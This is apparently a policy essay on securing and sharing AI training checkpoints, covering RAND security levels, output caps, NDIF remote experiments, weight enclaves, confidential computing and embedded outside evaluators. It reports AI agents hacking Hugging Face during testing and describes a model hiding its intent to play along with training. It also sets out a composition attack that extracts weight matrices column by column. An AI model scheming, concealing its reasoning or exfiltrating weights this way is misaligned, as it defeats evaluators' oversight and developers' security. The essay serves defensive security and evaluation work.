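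The format of the results also affects their size. A chart saved as a picture might take 100 KB, while the 12 numbers behind it, one for each checkpoint, take less than 100 bytes. If 50 researchers split a cap of 1.25 GB a year equally, each would have 25 MB, enough for 250 such pictures or more than 3 million such numbers.

Using a crosscoder on 12 checkpoints would increase the same project's data to about 390 TB of activations and a dictionary of almost 800 GB. The researchers would also need activations from all 12 checkpoints on the same texts, which is a practical reason to keep the checkpoints in one place.

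### How many people should have access

RAND's SL3 limits allow at most 100 people to run their own code behind an output cap, 50 to work on the isolated network, and 20 to copy the weights. People with access must also renew their permissions periodically.

The number of people with access matters because any of them could steal data or be blackmailed. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing data or having an attacker take over their account. By the same calculation as for several stores of weights, the chance that this happens to at least one person is about 9.5% for 100 people, 4.9% for 50 and 2% for 20. The possible harm is greater in the smaller groups, because someone who can make copies could take everything, while someone behind a strict cap can take very little. However, RAND also requires several people to approve each full copy.

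The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about these numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company drastically cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Output caps also caused a "heated debate". Supporters called them an extremely useful protection that would hardly affect legitimate work, while critics thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

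RAND argues that better interfaces ease the trade-off between security and productivity. This seems right for the theft of weights, because it makes little sense to count a researcher who can export 17 MB a month the same way as one who can copy a whole checkpoint. How many people should have access therefore depends partly on whether export caps work. If they do, a company can safely give more people access, but if the critics of caps are right, the case for very small teams becomes much stronger.

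Output caps do little for trade secrets, so a company that worries about its methods still has to limit who sees the training records.

### Sending the experiment to the weights

Researchers on open models have already developed a way to work on weights that are stored somewhere else. NNsight is a programming tool for describing an experiment on a model, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service that carries it out. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built them mainly because very large models are expensive and difficult to run. An experiment takes four steps:

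1. The researcher writes ordinary-looking code that says which internal values to read or change. NNsight records these instructions without running them.
2. It turns them into an "intervention graph", which lists the operations and where they attach to the model's own calculations, and sends this to the server.
3. The server runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the right points. If the model is spread over many processors, each receives the whole graph but handles only its own share of the weights.
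4. The server returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example, three lines of code set three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a high value while the model processes the prompt "The truth is the". This inverts the meaning of the output, so the model produces a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher receives the output without having to load the weights.

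Running experiments remotely can even be faster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching, a common method that replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input to see which ones matter. Sending the experiment to NDIF added a roughly constant delay regardless of model size. A researcher working without NDIF has to load the model first, which takes longer for larger models. In their set-up, NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

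They also compared NDIF with Petals, which sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back. Over a connection of about 60 MB a second, NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it did the editing and scoring on the server and returned only the scores. An output cap would likewise affect researchers who already calculate their results on the server much less than those who download activations.

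NDIF's safeguards, however, are designed for sharing open models. They keep users' experiments from interfering with each other, give users a copy of the parameters to work on instead of the originals, and admit only people whom the model's provider has authorized. They wouldn't stop an authorized user from marking a weight matrix for saving, and they don't need to, since the user could download an open model anyway. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that NDIF doesn't provide access to closed models, but they think companies could adopt the approach and keep their parameters secret. To keep them secret, a company would have to add an output cap or review each experiment.

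Experiments would be easier to review if they were always graphs of known operations, because a program could check each operation against a list. NNsight has moved away from this. Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) introduced an update that sends the source code of the user's functions to the server, partly so that the user and the server can run different versions of Python. Researchers can also send their own code libraries. This is more convenient, but a security team would have to treat what researchers send as arbitrary code and put it behind a cap.

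Companies have built similar systems for themselves. Anthropic's Garçon, which dates from 2021, lets the company's researchers inspect and change large models on a remote cluster by running arbitrary code. This makes it unsafe for several users to share one running model, so each needs their own, which is expensive. For a checkpoint archive, this could mean loading the same 2 TB several times. These copies are temporary and stay in the memory of machines the company already guards, but the security team still has to keep track of them.

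### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

The SL5 Standard, the March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, is much stricter than RAND's rules for SL3. The company would develop its models on a network with no outside connections. Staff would work directly on the most sensitive weights only in weight enclaves inside this network. Each enclave would be in a single building, and hardware would limit how much data could leave the enclave.

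Researchers could not program interactively inside an enclave. They would have to write their code elsewhere and have it tested and cryptographically signed before running it on the weights. This would be a big change for interpretability researchers, who often look at one result before deciding what to try next. Researchers could develop their code on less dangerous models in the rest of the network, where the rules would be looser. A company might also be able to put early checkpoints there, because the strictest rules apply only to models that pass a capability threshold.

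Large amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted physical media. If a crosscoder needed checkpoints from two enclaves, someone would have to carry one checkpoint, or its activations, to the other building. It would be better to put all the versions researchers want to compare in the same enclave from the start.

Even if every piece of code is signed, an attacker may be able to combine approved operations into something harmful. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. Matrix multiplication, which any model has to perform, is a simple example. Suppose a layer takes in 16,384 numbers. If an attacker sends in a 1 followed by 16,383 zeros, the multiplication returns the first column of the layer's weight matrix. Moving the 1 to the next position returns the second column, and after 16,384 runs the attacker has the whole matrix.

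The draft mentions two possible defenses. The processor could check that operations run only in an approved order, or the company could combine several operations into a single program and verify that the program as a whole doesn't leak weights. Both are easiest to apply to work that is the same every time, such as answering customers' questions. Interpretability researchers keep changing the order of operations, and they routinely insert chosen values into a layer and read the output, which an automatic check might not be able to distinguish from the attack.

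Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such defenses are feasible for the expected workloads, including mechanistic interpretability. They also leave open how much data an enclave should be able to send out. Their cap relies on the model being much larger than the results researchers need, and they call for other controls where it isn't. The 65 GB dictionary meets the size condition only if it stays in the enclave.

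### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is using it. The hardware creates a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read. The processor can also prove cryptographically which software it is running. In 2024, the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, but RAND thought the technology was not ready for production.

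Companies can now buy this protection for large models. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's older Hopper chips could protect a group of GPUs only by assigning the whole group to one customer, while its Blackwell B300 systems can protect sets of one, two, four or eight GPUs that share their connections with other customers. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says the system is ramping up to full production.

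Confidential computing seems to slow work only slightly. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98% of normal performance, which is presumably the best case. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, after changes to software and settings, models ran almost as fast with protection as without it. But these results are for inference. *The Serialized Bridge* notes that, on Hopper, work that was mostly calculation ran at close to normal speed, while work that moved a lot of data was slower. Interpretability projects that copy activations out of the GPU would probably slow down by more than 2%.

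The strength of the protection depends on the attacker. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the weights as encrypted the entire time, including in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026) instead says that the hardware controls who may read the GPU's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would be far too slow. The second description fits better with the SL5 draft, which requires tamper protection for accelerator memory because data is unencrypted there during computation. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that the commercial products don't claim to stop physical attacks and that some of Blackwell's protections depend on the machine's main processor. RAND's SL4 requires protection against physical attacks, so these products fall short of that level too.

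For a company's own researchers, the more important limitation is that confidential computing protects the weights from the people who run the machine but not from the people whose code runs in the sealed area. If researchers can run arbitrary code there, they can output the weights just as they could on an ordinary server. RAND therefore wants the sealed area to accept only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. Taken literally, this would also stop an interpretability tool from returning an activation or even a feature's score. A company would need separate audited code for research, with a cap on its output to limit how much of the weights a dishonest researcher could take.

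### The cost in research speed

Waiting for reviews matters much more than the computing overhead. At SL3, RAND wants security staff to review sensitive actions before they happen and warns that this may cause significant delays. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights have to wait at least 24 hours so that several people can object. If a company applied similar delays to every experiment, a study with 30 code revisions and one working day per review would be delayed by six weeks.

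Researchers can avoid most of this waiting by revising their experiments on a small open model first. If they did 25 of the 30 revisions on a model such as Pythia, only five days of waiting would remain. NNsight can also catch some errors before an experiment reaches the server, by checking the sizes and types of all the values without using the real values. Neither method helps with surprises that occur only in the large model, which are often the reason for studying it.

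*eDIF* (2025) reports on a feasibility study of a European remote-access service based on NNsight. Participants valued being able to change a model's internals without large computers of their own, and all of them wanted to keep their access. They also said that limited bandwidth and the lack of built-in support for training dictionaries remotely sometimes hindered their work. Researchers working under an output cap would probably face the same two problems, which arose in the study even though participants mostly used small models, such as GPT-2 and one with 8 billion parameters. A company that wants its researchers to accept a cap should therefore provide ready-made tools for training dictionaries where the weights are stored.

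Strict isolation burdens researchers more. At SL5, everyone who uses the isolated network would have to work in a shielded area without wireless devices, where two authorized people must be present at all times. Anyone without the highest clearance would need a constant escort. Even less extreme measures can delay research, as OpenAI's delays with Astra showed.

The delays would be worst for research by AI agents, which can write far more experiments in a day than people can review. Thiergart and colleagues would let agents run experiments without full human review in confined environments outside the enclaves, but an agent studying the weights of the most capable model would still need tested and signed code. Reviewed functions would suit this work well, because an agent could call the same approved measurement thousands of times on every checkpoint without another review.

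## Access for outside researchers and evaluators

Strict security rules keep the weights from outsiders who could check a company's claims about its models. RAND's SL3 rules deny third-party services access to the weights, and its SL4 rules bar third parties from both the weights and the protected set-up that holds them. But RAND also sees a danger in leaving everything to the company, because one security team's idiosyncratic view could affect people far outside the organization. It wants policymakers to be able to question companies about their plans.

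SL3 allows some outside access. An evaluator who sends questions to a checkpoint, or who works at a company computer and receives only results, never holds the weights. SL4 allows much less because outsiders can't use the protected set-up at all. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3, so arrangements possible today may become harder to keep as they improve their security.

### Why outsiders ask for intermediate checkpoints

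The most developed argument comes from Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). Apollo tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). It argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is careful about when it misbehaves and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do. A finished model might meet both conditions even if an earlier checkpoint did not. For example, a model might write midway through reinforcement learning that it is playing along with its training, then later stop writing such things down, so someone who tested only the final weights would miss that evidence.

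Apollo thinks scheming is likely easier to detect during training, though it is "very uncertain" about this. It also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, the argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo, because being wrong would do only modest harm. Outsiders can test intermediate checkpoints while training continues, so the tests needn't delay a release.

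Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during internal testing. This is a good reason to give outsiders access earlier, but a weaker reason to store old checkpoints, since evaluators could have tested whatever version was current at the time.

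### Five kinds of access

| Access | What it permits on checkpoints | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Benchmarks, and finding when a behavior appeared | Rivals could train on large amounts of output |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Testing what a snapshot could do after more training | Outsiders may create a dangerous version |
| Activations | Effective rank, probes, crosscoders, disabling attention heads | Enough activations can reveal weights |
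| Work on company premises | All of these, plus tracing behavior to training data | Trade secrets |
| A copy of the weights | Any study, including ones the company would not approve | Another store that a thief can rob |

Researchers can learn a lot from a model's answers alone. Schreiber and Goldstein's misalignment scores, for example, came from what their models wrote at each checkpoint. Companies have also given outsiders this kind of access for years. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. "Early" here means before release, so such a checkpoint may be almost finished, which doesn't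 help someone who wants to know what happened halfway through training.

A model's answers can show what it does but seldom why, which is the main reason Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls for access to its internals. With fine-tuning access, an evaluator can give a pretraining snapshot the short post-training it needs for a fair test, or find out how easily a thief could remove a later checkpoint's safety training.

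The table ranks access roughly by total exposure, but working on company premises may put the weights at less risk than sending activations over the internet. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) count stronger physical security as a benefit of bringing evaluators on site. They also warn that on-site evaluators will see more of the company's intellectual property, sometimes by accident.

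Apollo usefully distinguishes between these risks. Some information, such as training data or chains of thought, is valuable mainly in bulk, so a company can protect it by limiting how much leaves the company. For secrets that fit into a few sentences, such as the design of an algorithm, the company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

### METR's access at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to review this information and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six evaluators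 have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require certain redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

Whether METR can study intermediate checkpoints depends on which employees Anthropic has in mind. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. By that standard, METR could use any checkpoint that those employees can use, but neither METR nor staff could study one that Anthropic had deleted under its retention policy.

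METR has already published findings that differ from Anthropic's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A study of checkpoints could lose just as much evidence to redaction, since even a chart of scores against training steps would show competitors how long each stage lasted.

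### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI says assessors may receive model checkpoints, among other resources, depending on what each assessment needs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Two of the four agreements explicitly include checkpoints from training.

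| Assessor | Subject | Intermediate checkpoints | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Yes, selected ones | Redactions; staff remarks need confirmation |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Yes, relevant ones from that run | Redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not mentioned | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
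| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Probably needed, but not named | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

**Apollo Research** has the broadest of these assignments. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. They will receive checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. A change between two checkpoints is much easier to explain with the data and the engineers' decisions from the same period.

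Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information but can't demand them just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A checkpoint is especially valuable under this rule because evaluators who can test the model themselves don't need OpenAI to confirm a researcher's recollection.

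**METR** will set its own priorities within the selected run and can sample the relevant checkpoints, which seems to mean running them and reading the output without taking a copy. This is clearly better access than METR had on its previous visit. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues note that the three investigators couldn't query the model involved. They had only records of what it had already done, so they couldn't change the circumstances and see whether it behaved differently.

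**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has a narrower task. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, their raw chains of thought, and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. The announcement doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, though the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An intermediate checkpoint that OpenAI never released would presumably count as internal-only, so even if Transluce got access to one, the public might never see the results.

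Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyze models' internals to help OpenAI monitor and fix training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. That description seems fair. Goodfire's findings may make OpenAI's models safer, but they are weak evidence for someone who doubts what OpenAI says about its models.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. But for checkpoint research, a narrow agreement that names checkpoints may be more useful than a broad promise that doesn't specify whether they're included.

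*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible when the problem is a security hole that others could exploit. But in that time the company could also delete the checkpoint in which the evaluators found the problem, either deliberately or because its recovery system does so automatically. An agreement should therefore require the company to keep every checkpoint under study until the report is published and any dispute about it is over.

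### Government evaluators

Britain's AISI has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic lists AISI, the American institute CAISI, and METR among its outside testers, and OpenAI also named the British and American institutes in its 2025 survey answer. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers typically use an API, which lets them send questions to a model and receive its answers. These accounts don't establish that AISI has received a series of intermediate checkpoints or a copy of any weights.

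The US Congress is considering the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would also set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three was law as of December 4, 2026.

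Some states have moved sooner. Charnock and colleagues cite SB 315 in Illinois, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. An auditor might want checkpoints if a developer's framework promises tests during training, though the audit needn't involve them.

A law could give government evaluators access that doesn't depend on a company's invitation. At present, OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access it asks for. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can report this publicly and appeal to OpenAI's executives and the foundation board's safety committee, but the announced terms include no appeal to an outside authority. A legal right to inspect checkpoints would still be worth little without a rule on how long companies must keep them. Government evaluators wouldn't need their own copies. Storing the weights at a ministry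 would give thieves a second target, and the ministry would have to protect them to the same standard as the company.

### Academics and the risk of theft

The access arrangements of late 2026 serve a few specialized organizations that have questions about safety. They do little for a university researcher who wants to know how a very large model learns grammar or when its experts specialize. That researcher has to use open models, which are adequate for studying much of pretraining but poor substitutes for studying frontier post-training. Only companies would then be able to study the most important models closely, and nobody outside could replicate their findings.

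The usual reply is that every additional person or institution is another route to theft. How much force this has depends on what the company gives them. Suppose the company's own store has a 2% yearly chance of a breach. If it sends copies to five universities and each has an independent 10% chance, the total is:

1 − 0.98 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 42%

Now suppose the company instead admits six visitors, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of stealing the weights or letting an attacker in. The total is:

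1 − 0.98 × 0.999⁶ ≈ 2.6%

Even if each visitor were five times as risky, the risk of theft would be only 4.9%. These rates are assumptions, but university departments are unlikely to protect weights better than companies that struggle to reach SL3. The risk of theft is therefore a very good reason not to hand out copies, but it does little to justify refusing a small number of supervised visits.

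Visits have other drawbacks, though. The company has to vet people, find staff to help them and protect its trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising visitors, keeping them away from unrelated work, and making them wait before they take a job with a competitor, which few doctoral students would accept. Academics also need to publish enough detail for others to check their work, which is difficult if the company can remove the evidence. Remote experiments under an output cap, along the lines of NDIF, would prevent theft, but the company could still redact the evidence.

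Academics are more likely to get access to checkpoints from older models. Apollo suggests that evaluators and developers first work out their methods on an outdated training run, where leaked secrets matter less. A company could go further and publish the checkpoints of a model that is clearly weaker than the best open-weight one. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, so publishing its checkpoints would add little to the risk from theft. The company would first have to decide that its old methods no longer need protection. Academics would still be working with models behind the frontier, but they could study a frontier company's pretraining and reinforcement learning directly, which no open suite allows.

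### Letting outsiders write the experiment and staff run it

One compromise for current models gives outsiders no access to the weights. The evaluator writes a fixed set of tests, and the developer's staff run them on its checkpoints and return the model's answers. Apollo calls these "client-run checkpoint evals" and thinks developers should try them immediately. They would also be possible at SL4, where the evaluator couldn't enter the protected set-up.

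The developer has to run someone else's code next to its weights, so it needs to inspect the code first. It also has to share chains of thought, possibly a great many. Apollo would keep these on machines the developer controls and limit how much can leave, because a competitor would need them in bulk to train a copy of the model.

The same method works for training data. An evaluator can write instructions for an AI grader that looks for signs of scheming, and the company can run the grader over the data and report the scores. Apollo expects evaluators would need to see some raw examples to improve their instructions, and suggests returning only the highest-scoring ones.

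If two neighboring checkpoints behave very differently, a company could share only the training data used between them. This works best when the checkpoints are close together. If the company keeps checkpoints only from the start, middle and end of reinforcement learning, it would have to share about half of that stage's data.

Evaluators lose some independence when they don't run the experiment themselves. They can't follow up a strange answer until the company agrees to another round, which is why Apollo considers direct access through an API strictly more useful. They also have to trust the company to run the right checkpoint and return all the results. And the company sees the test questions, so it could train the next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats protecting evaluators' secrets as half of the problem, and explores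 cryptography and special hardware as ways to protect both their secrets and the company's.

Simpler precautions would also help. The company could give the evaluator a hash of each checkpoint as training proceeds, before anyone knows which ones will matter. The evaluator could then choose which checkpoints to test and watch staff repeat some of the tests on site. Suppose the company returns 100 results and has falsified 10. If the evaluator picks 20 at random to repeat, the chance of catching at least one false result is about 90%, but it drops to 20% if only one result is false.

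Spot checks therefore deter widespread cheating well but could easily miss the one checkpoint a company most wants to hide. Evaluators can reduce this problem by always repeating the tests on the checkpoints before and after a large change, and on the backup, if one exists, of any checkpoint the company says is missing or damaged. For those few checkpoints, it is worth bringing the evaluators on site and letting them run new tests of their own.
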